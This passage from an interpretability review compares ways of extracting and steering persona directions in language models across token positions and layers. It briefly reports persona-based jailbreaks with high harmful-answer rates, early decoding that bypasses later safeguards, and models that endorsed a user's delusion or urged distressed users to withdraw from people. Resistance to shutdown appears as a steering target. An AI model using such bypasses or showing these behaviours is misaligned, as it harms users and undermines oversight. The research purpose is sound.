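Xu points out that earlier work on learned prompts used both training and many positions. Single-token results suggest that the number of positions is not the main obstacle, though the two studies use different models. One position can hold enough information to produce a persona, but an ordinary prompt does not seem to put all of that information at the last token.

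Training rewards the learned token for encoding the text of the system prompt, so the token contains wording as well as whatever produces the character. It is therefore not a persona direction either. Dong and colleagues also tested a token trained only to make the model reproduce the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 21.41, far below the 60.37 for no system prompt. A vector can therefore encode an instruction's words without producing the instructed behaviour, which is a reason not to equate the wording part of a prompt-token reading with the trait.

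### The instruction or the tokens after it

Xu attributes the persona words to attention to the persona text, but editing the last prompt token cannot show this. In "As X, do Y", the task comes after the persona, so the activations at the task's tokens may also contain the persona. Response tokens could get the persona from those activations instead of from the persona text.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, finds an indirect route of this kind in a task unrelated to personas. The prompt contains an order's status and a rule that depends on it, such as cancelling the order only if it is pending. Li changes the status from pending to shipped but recomputes the keys and values only for the status itself. The model still acts on the old status. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is the new one, Llama-3.1-8B scores -0.028. Also recomputing the keys and values for everything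 after the status raises the score to 1.

Li proposes that the model computes the decision while processing the prompt and stores it at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. In three models, transferring the eight most influential of these positions recovers 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random positions.

A persona may work in the same way. After "As a doctor, review this plan", the tokens of the plan might already store what a doctor would notice about it. If so, averaging only over the user's question would not exclude the persona, and the model could respond in character without attending to the word "doctor".

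But playing a character through a whole answer is different from making one decision. When Li let the model reason in writing before deciding, updating the status alone was enough in an 8-billion-parameter model, because the model referred back to it while reasoning. A model writing a long answer in character may likewise refer back to the role instruction.

Researchers could test whether response tokens get the persona directly from the instruction by blocking attention from the response to the instruction while leaving the other prompt tokens unchanged. Measuring attention is easier but less conclusive. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures attention from selected parts of the model to the token that names an identity, compared with the average across identities. High attention to that token would show that the model uses a direct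 route, but not that the answer depends on it.

### A subspace read and edited across the whole prompt

Malik and ElSherief learn their persona directions from all the input tokens and also edit the activations at all of them, not just the last. Before the model starts its answer, they split each of these tokens' activations into a part inside the persona subspace and a remainder, then scale the persona part up or down. They don't edit the response tokens, so the change can affect the answer only through attention and through the last prompt token.

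Editing every position succeeds where Xu's edit failed, at least for some personas. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weakening the subspace for an Indian cultural identity cut the persona score by 79%, and strengthening it raised the score by 93%. For a persona that refuses to answer, the changes were only -4.3% and +1.1%, neither statistically significant. Editing every position may work better partly because it also reaches any tokens that store conclusions drawn from the instruction. The models and measures also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

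Malik and ElSherief compared three ways of reading the emoji persona: averaging all the input tokens, averaging only the instruction's tokens, and taking the last token. Averaging all the input tokens gave the strongest and most consistent control, while taking the last token gave weaker control. We would expect this if a direction works best on the kinds of token it came from, but the result does not show that the average contains a purer version of the persona.

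The method may still find the instruction rather than the persona, because its classifiers can succeed by detecting the extra words in the prompt. For example, the emoji prompt differs from the comparison prompt, "You are an assistant", only by adding that the assistant uses emoji.

One experiment suggests that the subspace represents more than the presence of an instruction. Malik and ElSherief extracted a subspace for avoiding commas and applied it to 66 tasks that also contained other instructions. At the strongest suppression, compliance with the comma rule fell by 44%, while compliance with the other instructions stayed within 8% of its original level. Suppressing a general signal that an instruction is present should have affected compliance with all of them.

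The subspace could still represent the wording of one instruction, since the extraction prompt and the test prompts all mention commas. A rule about commas is also very different from a character trait. A better comparison prompt for emoji would add a different requirement of the same length, such as using semicolons. Another useful test would be to apply the emoji subspace to the prompt for a frustrated assistant. If this reduced the frustration, the subspace would contain something the two instructions share.

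Using many directions does not avoid these problems. For the emoji persona, the first direction has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the difference of means from the same activations. The subspace spanned by all 22 directions contains 90% of that difference's squared length, so it includes most of what the simpler method picks up, wanted or not.

The subspace also doesn't contain all of the persona information. When it is removed, linear classifiers can no longer tell prompts with a persona from those without one, but non-linear classifiers still reach 63% to 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

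### Earlier response tokens as a source

The model's own earlier answers in a conversation may also supply the persona. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report two small experiments on this in *Where is the Mind?*, a paper about which parts of a language model could count as minds. Both experiments use Qwen3-32B and a conversation in which the user gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. During this conversation, the model's activations drift away from the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis.

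The first experiment uses capping, which pushes an activation back towards the assistant end whenever it passes a threshold. Beckmann and Butlin cap activations only while the model is producing its own turns. Capping keeps the readings at those turns near the assistant end but barely changes the readings at the user's tokens.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while processing the user's text, and its own persona only during its own turns. If they are right, a persona reading from user tokens would reflect the user more than the model. An average over the whole prompt, which includes the user's message, would mix the two.

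Capping a layer can affect other tokens' activations only at later layers, unless it also changes the text. The experiment's comparison is therefore informative only if the user-token reading comes from a layer after the first capped one.

If the model's persona is absent from the user's tokens, something must restore it when the next answer begins. In the second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin shift the stored keys and values at the model's earlier response tokens about 15% towards the assistant, at layers 32 to 47, without changing the text of the conversation. Asked ten times who it is, the model always calls itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. On 12 further questions, the edit reduces a judge's score for how far the answers depart from the assistant, from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9.

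The edited keys and values evidently influence the persona of later answers. Beckmann and Butlin call both experiments preliminary, and they cover only one conversation in one model. The persona in that conversation also developed over several turns, and a model given a role instruction in the system prompt might rely less on its earlier answers.

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) test personas set by system prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They use two characters, a terse emergency nurse and an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. While the model answers a question about a dead sourdough starter as the nurse, they replace its keys and values with those from a run as the graduate.

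Replacing the whole cache produced 24.8 words or phrases typical of the graduate per 100 words, but the text became repetitive. Replacing only layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 per 100 words, with less repetition. However, the graduate's cache includes the graduate's own answer, so the model may have copied phrases such as "oh no" from that answer instead of adopting the persona.

In a control experiment, Sun and colleagues run the model under both system prompts on an identical sequence of response tokens, as in shared-response reading. At each token, they overwrite the nurse run's keys and values with those from the graduate run. The activations at layer 28 still move towards the graduate, so differences in the text of the answers cannot explain the whole shift. The control does not test whether the model goes on to write like the graduate.

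Sun and colleagues also pushed activations towards a target persona at layer 24 or 28 while the model was writing. By the next step, the activation had moved in nearly the opposite direction, by 98% to 100% of the size of the push. They describe this as the model restoring its state, but it may only reflect how the architecture works. Each new token starts with its own residual stream, so a push applied at one token does not automatically carry over to the next. The push can persist only through its effects on the stored keys and values and on the choice of words.

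To remove an instruction's influence from a response-token reading, researchers have to delete the instruction from the text and run the model again over the remaining conversation, including the same response. Deleting only the instruction's keys and values from the cache is not enough, because the model computed the response's keys and values with the instruction in place.

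## How the choice of layer changes each reading

Attention carries an instruction's content to later tokens one layer at a time, so readings from the same token can contain different information at different layers. We can derive part of this pattern from the architecture of language models alone.

### What each layer can add

The residual stream at a token begins as an embedding, a fixed vector for that token. Each layer adds the output of an attention step and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. After layer $\ell$, the difference between two conditions at one token is therefore

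$$\Delta h_\ell = \Delta h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\Delta A_k + \Delta M_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are the attention and MLP outputs at layer $k$.

In a shared-response reading, the response tokens are identical, so $\Delta h_0$ is exactly zero in models that handle word order inside attention, such as Llama and Qwen. An MLP cannot create a difference at a token where none exists, so in these models every difference in the reading begins with attention. In models that add a position vector to the embedding, a longer instruction would shift the response and change $h_0$.

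In the first layer, the value vector at each of the instruction's tokens depends only on that token's own embedding, because no token has yet received information from another. A response token can therefore pick up a blend of "reckless" and "harmful" in that layer, but it needs at least one more layer to pick up the fact that those words describe the speaker.

The last prompt token is usually the same marker in both conditions, so a reading there is also zero at the embedding layer. An average over all the prompt tokens reflects only which words the prompt contains at that layer, not their order, so "be kind to the cruel man" and "be cruel to the kind man" have the same average embedding. Own-response replay and written-response contrasts reflect the words of the responses at that layer.

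After the last layer, the activation at each token determines the logits for the next token. No later attention step can pass this activation to other positions, so it affects only that prediction. Traces of earlier information may remain, because layers add to the residual stream and do not automatically erase it, but training puts little pressure on the model to preserve them.

| Reading | Embedding | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
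|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens, averaged | Wording only | Mostly wording | Wording, role-following, trait | Predictions of the prompt's next tokens |
| Last prompt token | Zero | Traces of wording | Role-following, trait, plans | First token of the answer |
| Shared response | Zero | Traces of wording | Role-following, trait | Words each speaker would use next |
| Own-response replay | Response text only | Mostly response text | All four parts | Next words, averaged |
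| Written-response contrast | Response text only | Mostly response text | Response text, trait | Next words, averaged |

Only the embedding column is exact. The derivation does not say where the middle layers begin, or how large the trait component becomes there.

### Form and meaning at different depths

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a similar progression in Llama 2 13B chat, an older model with 40 layers. They studied user personas, the model's representations of the person asking, such as "selfish" or "altruistic". They turned statements about a persona into yes-or-no questions and built vectors from the appended answer letters, as Panickssery and colleagues did.

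Ghandeharioun and colleagues also built vectors for refusing and for fulfilling requests, using training texts with opposite meanings but much the same vocabulary. The cosine between the two vectors was very high up to layer 7, fell to a minimum around layer 15, then rose again until about layer 27. They attribute the early similarity to shared words and the late similarity to shared predictions, since "Yes" is the matching answer for both vectors.

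The persona vectors followed the progression less closely. Subtracting the selfish vector should mean much the same as adding the altruistic one, but the first involves a "No" answer and the second a "Yes". Vectors with a "Yes" answer resembled one another regardless of their meaning. This effect of the answer word was visible at layer 5, stronger at layer 13 and only slightly weaker in later layers.

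In later layers, the vectors reflected meaning as well as form. Among vectors with a "Yes" answer, pro-social and anti-social personas did not separate at layer 5, began to separate at layer 13, and formed two clear clusters by layer 27.

Steering was most effective at layer 13, among every second layer from 5 to 39. Without intervention, the model answered 39% of a set of disguised harmful requests, and subtracting the selfish vector at layer 13 raised this to 52%. The form of the answer still strongly affected the vectors at that layer, and the clusters were clearest much later, at layer 27. Steering was less effective at layer 27, possibly because fewer layers remained to act on the change.

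The same study tested early decoding. The researchers took the activation at the last prompt token from an intermediate layer and moved it to the final layer, so that the model chose its first token from the earlier activation. The model answered the most requests when the activation came from layer 25. It answered 40% of them, almost the same share as without intervention. But different layers produced answers to different requests, and 55% of the requests received an answer from at least one layer after layer 13.

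Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that harmful content persists in earlier layers and that safeguards act later. The 55% counts a success at any of several layers, so it is not directly comparable with the 39% from a single attempt. The result still suggests that a reading at the last prompt token can correspond to the start of an answer at one layer and the start of a refusal at another.

### A sharp turn at one attention layer

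In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) followed persona directions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used response averages from the standard procedure for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). At every layer, they computed the direction before and after the attention step and the MLP.

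In both models, the direction changed gradually through the early layers and then turned sharply after one attention step, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. It then stayed stable through the final layer. Ordinary text did not produce this pattern.

A sharp turn means that the attention step adds a lot. If the existing difference is $u$ and attention adds a perpendicular vector $a$, the direction turns by

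$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

A turn of 45° would require $a$ to be as long as everything the earlier layers had built up. Since these readings start with differences in the response text, the turn may happen where information from the instruction becomes larger than the differences between the words. Repeating the experiment with shared responses could test this, because the text would not differ.

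Attention in each layer consists of parallel parts called heads. To find which heads were responsible, Izawa and colleagues gave each one a contribution score. If $f$ is the difference of means, $o_i$ the output of head $i$, $W_i$ the matrix that maps this output into the residual stream, and $A$ the whole attention output, the score is

$$s_i = \langle f(o_i)W_i,\; f(A)\rangle$$

The whole output is the sum of the heads' contributions, so the scores add up to $\lVert f(A)\rVert^2$. A head with a high score supplies a large share of the persona difference at that layer, while a head with a negative score reduces it. For all six personas, the three highest-scoring heads were 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20, and 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14.

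The researchers then tested whether the parts of the model they had identified from the geometry affect behaviour. They added persona vectors to the output of each attention step and MLP in turn. Trait scores rose substantially only when they added the vectors at the attention layers they had identified, except for hallucination in Qwen, where layer 19 worked best. Adding the vectors to the individual heads also raised the scores.

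In the opposite test, they gave Qwen the role instructions and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect, and zeroing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 had little effect.

These tests show that the heads help carry a persona from the instruction into the response, but not whether they carry the specific trait or a general signal to play a role. The same heads serve personas as different as evil and humorous, which could happen in either case.

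Removing the heads in layers 20 and 15 did not lower scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, so the heads are not needed for following instructions in general. But IFEval tests requirements such as format and length, not role-play. A more direct test would subtract the average of the six personas from each head's vector and check whether the remainder still brings out the individual traits.

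The direction stays stable after the turn, which also counts against the part of the predicted profile where late layers represent the next token more strongly. Averaging may explain the stability, because predictions for hundreds of different next tokens partly cancel while anything constant across the response remains. If so, late layers should be a bigger problem for a reading at the last prompt token than for a response average.

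The turn occurs at different depths in different models. Layer 20 is about 70% of the way through Qwen's 28 layers, while layer 14 is less than halfway through Llama's 32. Izawa and colleagues found several sharp turns in gemma-3-12b-it. It is therefore unclear whether Nadaf's pooled band, layers 12 to 35 of 48 in a larger Qwen model, lies before, after or across such a turn.

### Recognising a trait and showing it

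Some studies find personality information much earlier than these turns. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave several models 60 statements from a Big Five questionnaire and asked which of the five traits each statement described. They trained a linear classifier at each layer on the last token's activations and tested it on held-out statements. Accuracy rose sharply to a high level by about a fifth of the way through each model, then stayed roughly constant.

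This measures recognition. A model can recognise that a statement about making friends concerns extraversion without being extraverted or writing like an extravert. Vocabulary alone, which is available from the first layers, may be enough to recognise the topic.

To show a trait, a model has to combine it with the user's question and the answer so far, then choose suitable words. We expect this to need more layers. Harada and Hamada give a similar explanation for why their signal appears in earlier layers than in studies of personality in responses.

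In one of those studies, *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) instructed 11 open models to answer questions with neurotic, extraverted or agreeable personalities, then trained classifiers to identify the personality from the activations. They measured V-information, the amount by which the activations reduce a classifier's uncertainty about the label. They conclude that models encode personality for responding mainly in the middle and upper layers.

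| Layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average V-information |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.42 |
| 4–7 | 0.88 |
| 8–11 | 1.04 |
| 12–15 | 1.10 |
| 16–31 | 1.10 |

The values level off almost exactly at $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$, the maximum for three equally common labels if the unit is nats. Layers 4 to 7 therefore already reach about 80% of the maximum. These layers are between an eighth and a quarter of the way through the model, close to where Harada and Hamada's accuracy levels off, so the two results differ less than their descriptions suggest.

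The later plateau also reflects a limit of the measure, because once a classifier can identify all three personalities, its accuracy cannot rise with anything that further layers add. The prompts assign the personality, so the classifier could also succeed by using the instruction's wording. Ju and colleagues say in one place that the activation comes from the final output token and in another that it comes from the final input token. At an input token, the model has not yet produced a response that could show a personality.

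Interventions give better evidence that recognising a trait and showing it are separate. Harada and Hamada identified neurons that responded selectively to each trait and set them to extreme values. For some traits, this moved the classifier's result to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The effect on the trait name the model generated reached only about 50%, and the intervention often affected other traits too. The model was still naming a trait, though, rather than acting on it.

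Izawa and colleagues changed the character of whole answers, and the layers that worked were well beyond the first fifth of both models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier can identify an assigned personality from layers 4 to 7, but the attention step with the strongest effect on expression is at layer 14. The traits and methods differ, so the gap may not be exactly this size. Still, these results suggest that an early layer where a trait is easy to detect can be a poor place to look for the disposition to show it.

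### How persona and task combine at each depth

Xu also compares depths when testing whether persona and task effects are additive. The table gives the median KL divergence after substituting the sum of the two effects, for the 12 combinations of short personas and tasks.

| Model and layer | Last prompt token | First generated token | Second generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
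| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, layer 7 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, layer 11 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, layer 15 | 0.065 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 9 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 14 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 20 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.040 |

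A low value means that the sum is a good substitute, not that the persona is strongly present. At early layers, the activations from the four prompts have passed through too few layers to diverge much from their shared embedding, so the sum is almost bound to be a good substitute.

Later layers are more informative. At layer 14 of Gemma, the sum is a much worse substitute at the last prompt token than at the first generated token (0.371 against 0.049). With longer personas, the gap is smaller but still large (0.229 against 0.056). Xu concludes that the substitution works further into the network at the first generated tokens than at the last prompt token.

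However, the Qwen results do not support this for the first generated token. In both models, that token has higher values than the last prompt token at the latest layers in the table. At layer 20 with longer personas, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gives 0.198 at the last prompt token, 0.231 at the first generated token and 0.279 at the second.

A difference of means averages over many questions, which assumes that the persona changes activations in much the same way for each one. When persona and task interact strongly, the average describes individual cases poorly. At Gemma's layer 14, averaging works less well at the last prompt token than at the first response tokens, but Xu's results do not support the same conclusion for every model.

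### Choosing a layer by separability

The usual way to choose a layer is to steer at many layers and keep the one that works best. Izawa and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer this way and chose layer 20 for most traits in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama. These layers are at or just after the sharp turns that Izawa and colleagues later found.

A full search is expensive. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested whether the geometry of the training activations could identify a good layer without one. For each layer, they projected the activations onto the difference of means and computed

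$$d' = \frac{\left|\bar{\kappa}_+ - \bar{\kappa}_-\right|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

where $\bar{\kappa}_+$ and $\bar{\kappa}_-$ are the average projections for the two sets of examples, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. A high $d'$ means that the two sets are far apart compared with the spread within each.

The experiment compared $d'$ with a full sweep of layers 10 to 31, using five steering strengths at each layer. It covered three models and five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, resistance to shutdown, acceptance of correction, and preference for immediate rewards. For each behaviour, one system prompt instructed the model to show it and another instructed the model to show its opposite.

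The prompt reading uses the last token before the response, with the system prompt in place. For the two response readings, Hundia and colleagues removed the system prompt before running the model over its own answers, so these readings are written-response contrasts.

In the table below, the median gain is the share of the best layer's improvement achieved by the layer with the highest $d'$. The last two columns give the published steering scores, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1.

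| Reading | Highest $d'$, by model and behaviour | Median gain at highest-$d'$ layer | Average score, highest-$d'$ layer | Average score, best layer in full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 5.2 to 29.3 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Response average | 1.2 to 6.9 | 89% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Last response token | 0.9 to 4.0 | 33% | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The last prompt token had by far the highest $d'$, but choosing a layer by $d'$ was less reliable for it than for the response average. For hallucination in Llama, the layer with the highest $d'$ scored 0.44 and the best layer scored 0.97. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the best one raised the median gain to 99% for the last prompt token and 100% for the response average.

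Wording is a likely reason for the high values. A repeated system prompt increases the distance between the two sets far more than the spread within them, which raises $d'$ even if the trait component stays the same.

In this example with invented numbers, wording and trait lie on perpendicular axes, and each set has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Layer | Wording difference | Trait difference | $d'$ | Cosine with trait |
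|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 | 1 | $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$ | 0.24 |
| Later | 1 | 3 | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ | 0.95 |

Choosing by $d'$ selects the earlier layer, although its direction mostly encodes wording. Reading from response tokens without the instruction avoids this error, but choosing by $d'$ can still favour layers that encode differences in the style or length of the answers.

Hundia and colleagues also tested whether projections could identify which steered answers showed the behaviour. For sycophancy, the prompt directions had a $d'$ of 14.3 to 20.8, but at the highest-$d'$ layer the agreement between projection and behaviour was -0.06 to 0.13 in the three models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They point out that the training activations come from before the answer and the test activations from the answer itself. The directions may also separate system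 prompts rather than degrees of sycophancy.

Researchers could improve $d'$ by using several phrasings of each instruction, building the direction from some and calculating $d'$ from the others. This would penalise layers that encode the particular sentences used, although words that occur in every phrasing would still inflate $d'$.

### Changing the layer during generation

A fixed layer may not suit every persona or every point in an answer. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) choose a new layer for each persona at every generated token. They compute the cosine between the current activation and the persona vector at each layer, average it over the last 32 steps, and subtract a running average to remove the layer's usual offset. They then compare each persona's value with the other personas' values at the same layer, and add the persona's vector at the layer where its value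 stands out most.

In one example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without steering, the directions for power-seeking and resistance to correction stood out at different layers, and those layers changed during the answer. A single vector averaged over a whole response may therefore combine early tokens for which the chosen layer worked well with later tokens for which it didn't.

SYNC steered more strongly than the alternatives in 21 of 28 tests, and the difference was significant in 15. Layer choice may not explain all of the gain, because SYNC also adds an average of the persona vectors at every layer while the model processes the prompt. SYNC also failed badly in some cases. In Mistral, with vectors from response averages, its effect on sycophancy was -0.014, compared with 0.299 for vectors at fixed layers.

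Wicaksana and colleagues define the selected layer for each persona relative to the other personas, so changing one persona in the set could change the layer for another. A vector that encodes wording could also have a high cosine wherever the model processes similar words. For both reasons, the selected layer may not be where a trait is represented most purely.

### Comparing token positions fairly

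In Hundia and colleagues' scores, the choice of layer changes which position does better. At the layer with the highest $d'$, the response average leads the last prompt token by 0.81 to 0.80. After a full sweep of layers for both positions, the last prompt token leads by 0.95 to 0.89. Each position has its own best layer, and using $d'$ to choose the layer for both favours the position for which that shortcut works better.

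Even the result of the full sweep depends on one behaviour, resistance to shutdown, where the best layers averaged 0.99 for the last prompt token and 0.69 for the response average. Without that behaviour, both positions average 0.94. With only 32 test prompts per behaviour, small differences between positions may also be noise.

A fair comparison needs a full sweep of layers for each position, with the steering strength chosen separately at each layer. It also needs one set of questions for choosing the layer and another for reporting the result, which Hundia and colleagues use. They stop at layer 31 in all three models, which leaves the last quarter of Gemma-2-9B-IT's 42 layers untested.

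The sweep should also vary the layer where researchers read a direction separately from the layer where they add it. If they always use the same layer for both, a poor result at layer 10 could mean that the direction there is poor or that layer 10 is a bad place to intervene. Adding the layer-10 direction at layer 20, and the layer-20 direction at layer 10, would help separate these explanations. Frising and Balcells found no systematic difference when they changed the layer where they added their directions, but Chen and colleagues did find one.

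The best layer for steering may not be the best for monitoring. Frising and Balcells' directions separated adjectives for high and low trait levels best in the middle to late layers, but the choice of layer made no systematic difference to their steering. A layer sweep for a monitor should measure how well projections follow the trait on prompts and answers not used to build the direction.

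## Testing directions when no role instruction is present

A monitor usually runs on conversations in which nobody has asked the model to play a role. In these conversations, the projection onto a direction that represents a trait should still rise when the model shows the trait for some other reason, such as fine-tuning or the course of the conversation, and adding the direction should produce the trait. If the direction represents only role-following, neither should happen, although adding it might make the model more likely to take on a role if someone asked.

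Nadaf's fine-tuned models provide one such test because they answered without a system prompt. Lu and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues' persona vectors can also detect shifts in behaviour after fine-tuning. The evidence below comes from ordinary conversations, base models and steering without an instruction.

### The main direction among 275 roles

The Assistant Axis is the best-studied candidate for the role-following component. Lu and colleagues computed it in three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), mostly using response averages at the middle layer.

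The criteria for judging role-playing affect what the axis contains. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, counted a role as fully played if, for example, the model gave itself another name or did not mention that it was an AI. This measures whether the model gave up its usual identity more than how well it portrayed the role. Ten responses out of 1,200 were enough for a role to receive a vector.

Lu and colleagues obtained 377 to 463 vectors per model. They subtracted the average vector from each one and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. The first component was similar in all three models, and the roles' positions on it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Roles such as evaluator and reviewer were at one end, near the default assistant, while bards and ghosts were at the other. The Assistant Axis, which is the default assistant's average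 vector minus the average for fully played roles, had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with this component at the middle layer.

If every role required the same amount of role-following, subtracting the average vector would remove it from the first component but not from the Assistant Axis, because the default assistant is not playing a role. The first component can contain role-following only if some roles require more of it than others, and a ghost probably requires more than a reviewer. The cosine of 0.71 between the axis and the first component means that about half of the axis's squared length lies along that component, so the other half could include whatever all the roles share.

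Some results fit the role-following interpretation well. When Lu and colleagues instructed Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen. When they also steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In another test, angel and demon prompts put the model at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers to a later question. The axis seems to reflect whether the model is playing a character, while other directions must distinguish good characters from bad ones.

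The axis probably also contains trait content. Its assistant end is associated with traits such as "transparent" and "grounded", and its other end with "enigmatic" and "dramatic". Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits. For each trait, they subtracted responses to an instruction to avoid it from responses to an instruction to show it. Much of the role-following should cancel because both sides have an instruction, but the first component still ran from calm and conscientious traits to flippant and bitter ones. This is only moderate evidence, because an instruction to be bitter takes the model further from its default than an instruction to be pleasant does.

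Persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training, produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate, usually because the model gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. The axis may contain harmlessness, or steering may only have stopped the model from playing the harmful role, and the jailbreak results do not distinguish between these explanations.

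### Conversations that drift without an instruction

Lu and colleagues then measured the axis in conversations without a system prompt. Three other language models took turns playing the user. For each combination of models, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. They averaged the activations over each response and projected the averages onto the axis.

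The models stayed close to the assistant in coding and writing conversations but drifted away from it in therapy and philosophy. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them near it, while disclosures of emotional distress and pressure to describe their own experience moved them away.

So the axis reflects more than obedience to a system prompt. Some of these messages asked for a role indirectly, for example by requesting a particular authorial voice, but users who described a painful experience were not asking the model to take on a role.

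The response text is a more serious problem. An answer about loneliness differs from an answer about code in vocabulary and style, and averaging over response tokens includes these differences. The projection could fall because the model is writing about feelings, even if its disposition is unchanged. One could test this by appending the same neutral response to a therapy conversation and a coding conversation, then comparing the projections from that response's tokens. Any difference would have to come from the preceding conversation.

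Lu and colleagues also used the latest user message to predict the next response's projection onto the axis. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection, but only 10% of the variation in its change from the previous response. They conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. However, consecutive messages in a conversation tend to have the same subject, so a regression that only distinguished therapy from coding could predict the positions well and the changes poorly. Repeating the analysis within each domain would test for this.

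Interventions provide better evidence that the axis affects behaviour in these conversations. Lu and colleagues replayed a few of them with the same user messages while capping the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection they allow.

In one conversation, Qwen came to endorse a user's belief that they were uncovering a new kind of mind, but with capping it gave measured answers. In others, the models encouraged distressed users to withdraw from other people, but suggested seeking support when capped. The subject of these conversations, not a role instruction, had drawn the models away from the assistant. The axis therefore contains something that affects how a model treats a user, though these are only a few examples, and Lu and colleagues also used them to validate their choice of cap.

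### Steering base models

A base model has not been trained to act as an assistant, so it has no assistant character to leave when it takes on a role. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times each at every steering strength.

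Steering towards the assistant produced more completions about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer about religious or spiritual purposes. The models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Because the openings assign no role and a base model has little training in following instructions, these results are the clearest evidence that the axis encodes traits, in particular helpfulness and agreeableness.

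Despite this result, the axis may still partly reflect role-following. The same vector could contain both a helpful disposition, which affects models with and without chat training, and a signal about leaving the assistant role, which matters only after chat training. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that the axis mainly inherits from helpful human characters and later acquires associations such as being an AI.

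They also ran the base version of Gemma on the responses the chat version wrote. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the chat version. This shows that a model doesn't need chat training to distinguish these characters when it reads their words. But both versions processed the same text, so much of the agreement may come from the text itself.

The cosines between the two versions' vectors for the same role were even higher, above 0.99. A role vector is an average, not a difference between conditions, so it includes everything the activations share across roles. Unless one subtracts this shared part, two role vectors can have a cosine close to 1 even if their role-specific parts agree less well.

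### Steering 53 traits

Broad axes may behave differently from directions for single traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* uses role instructions to extract directions for 53 traits, then tests the directions without those instructions. It uses Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Some of the traits are general, such as sarcasm, and others are specific to clinicians, primary school teachers and AI agents.

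The study gives each trait one of three labels. A trait is natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is steerable if the unsteered model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if the score is low and steering hardly raises it, or if the extraction fails.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
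|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, without "evil" |
| Primary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

In total, 28 directions in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss-20b produced their trait when the model had no instruction to show it. These directions must therefore do more than affect how the model follows role instructions.

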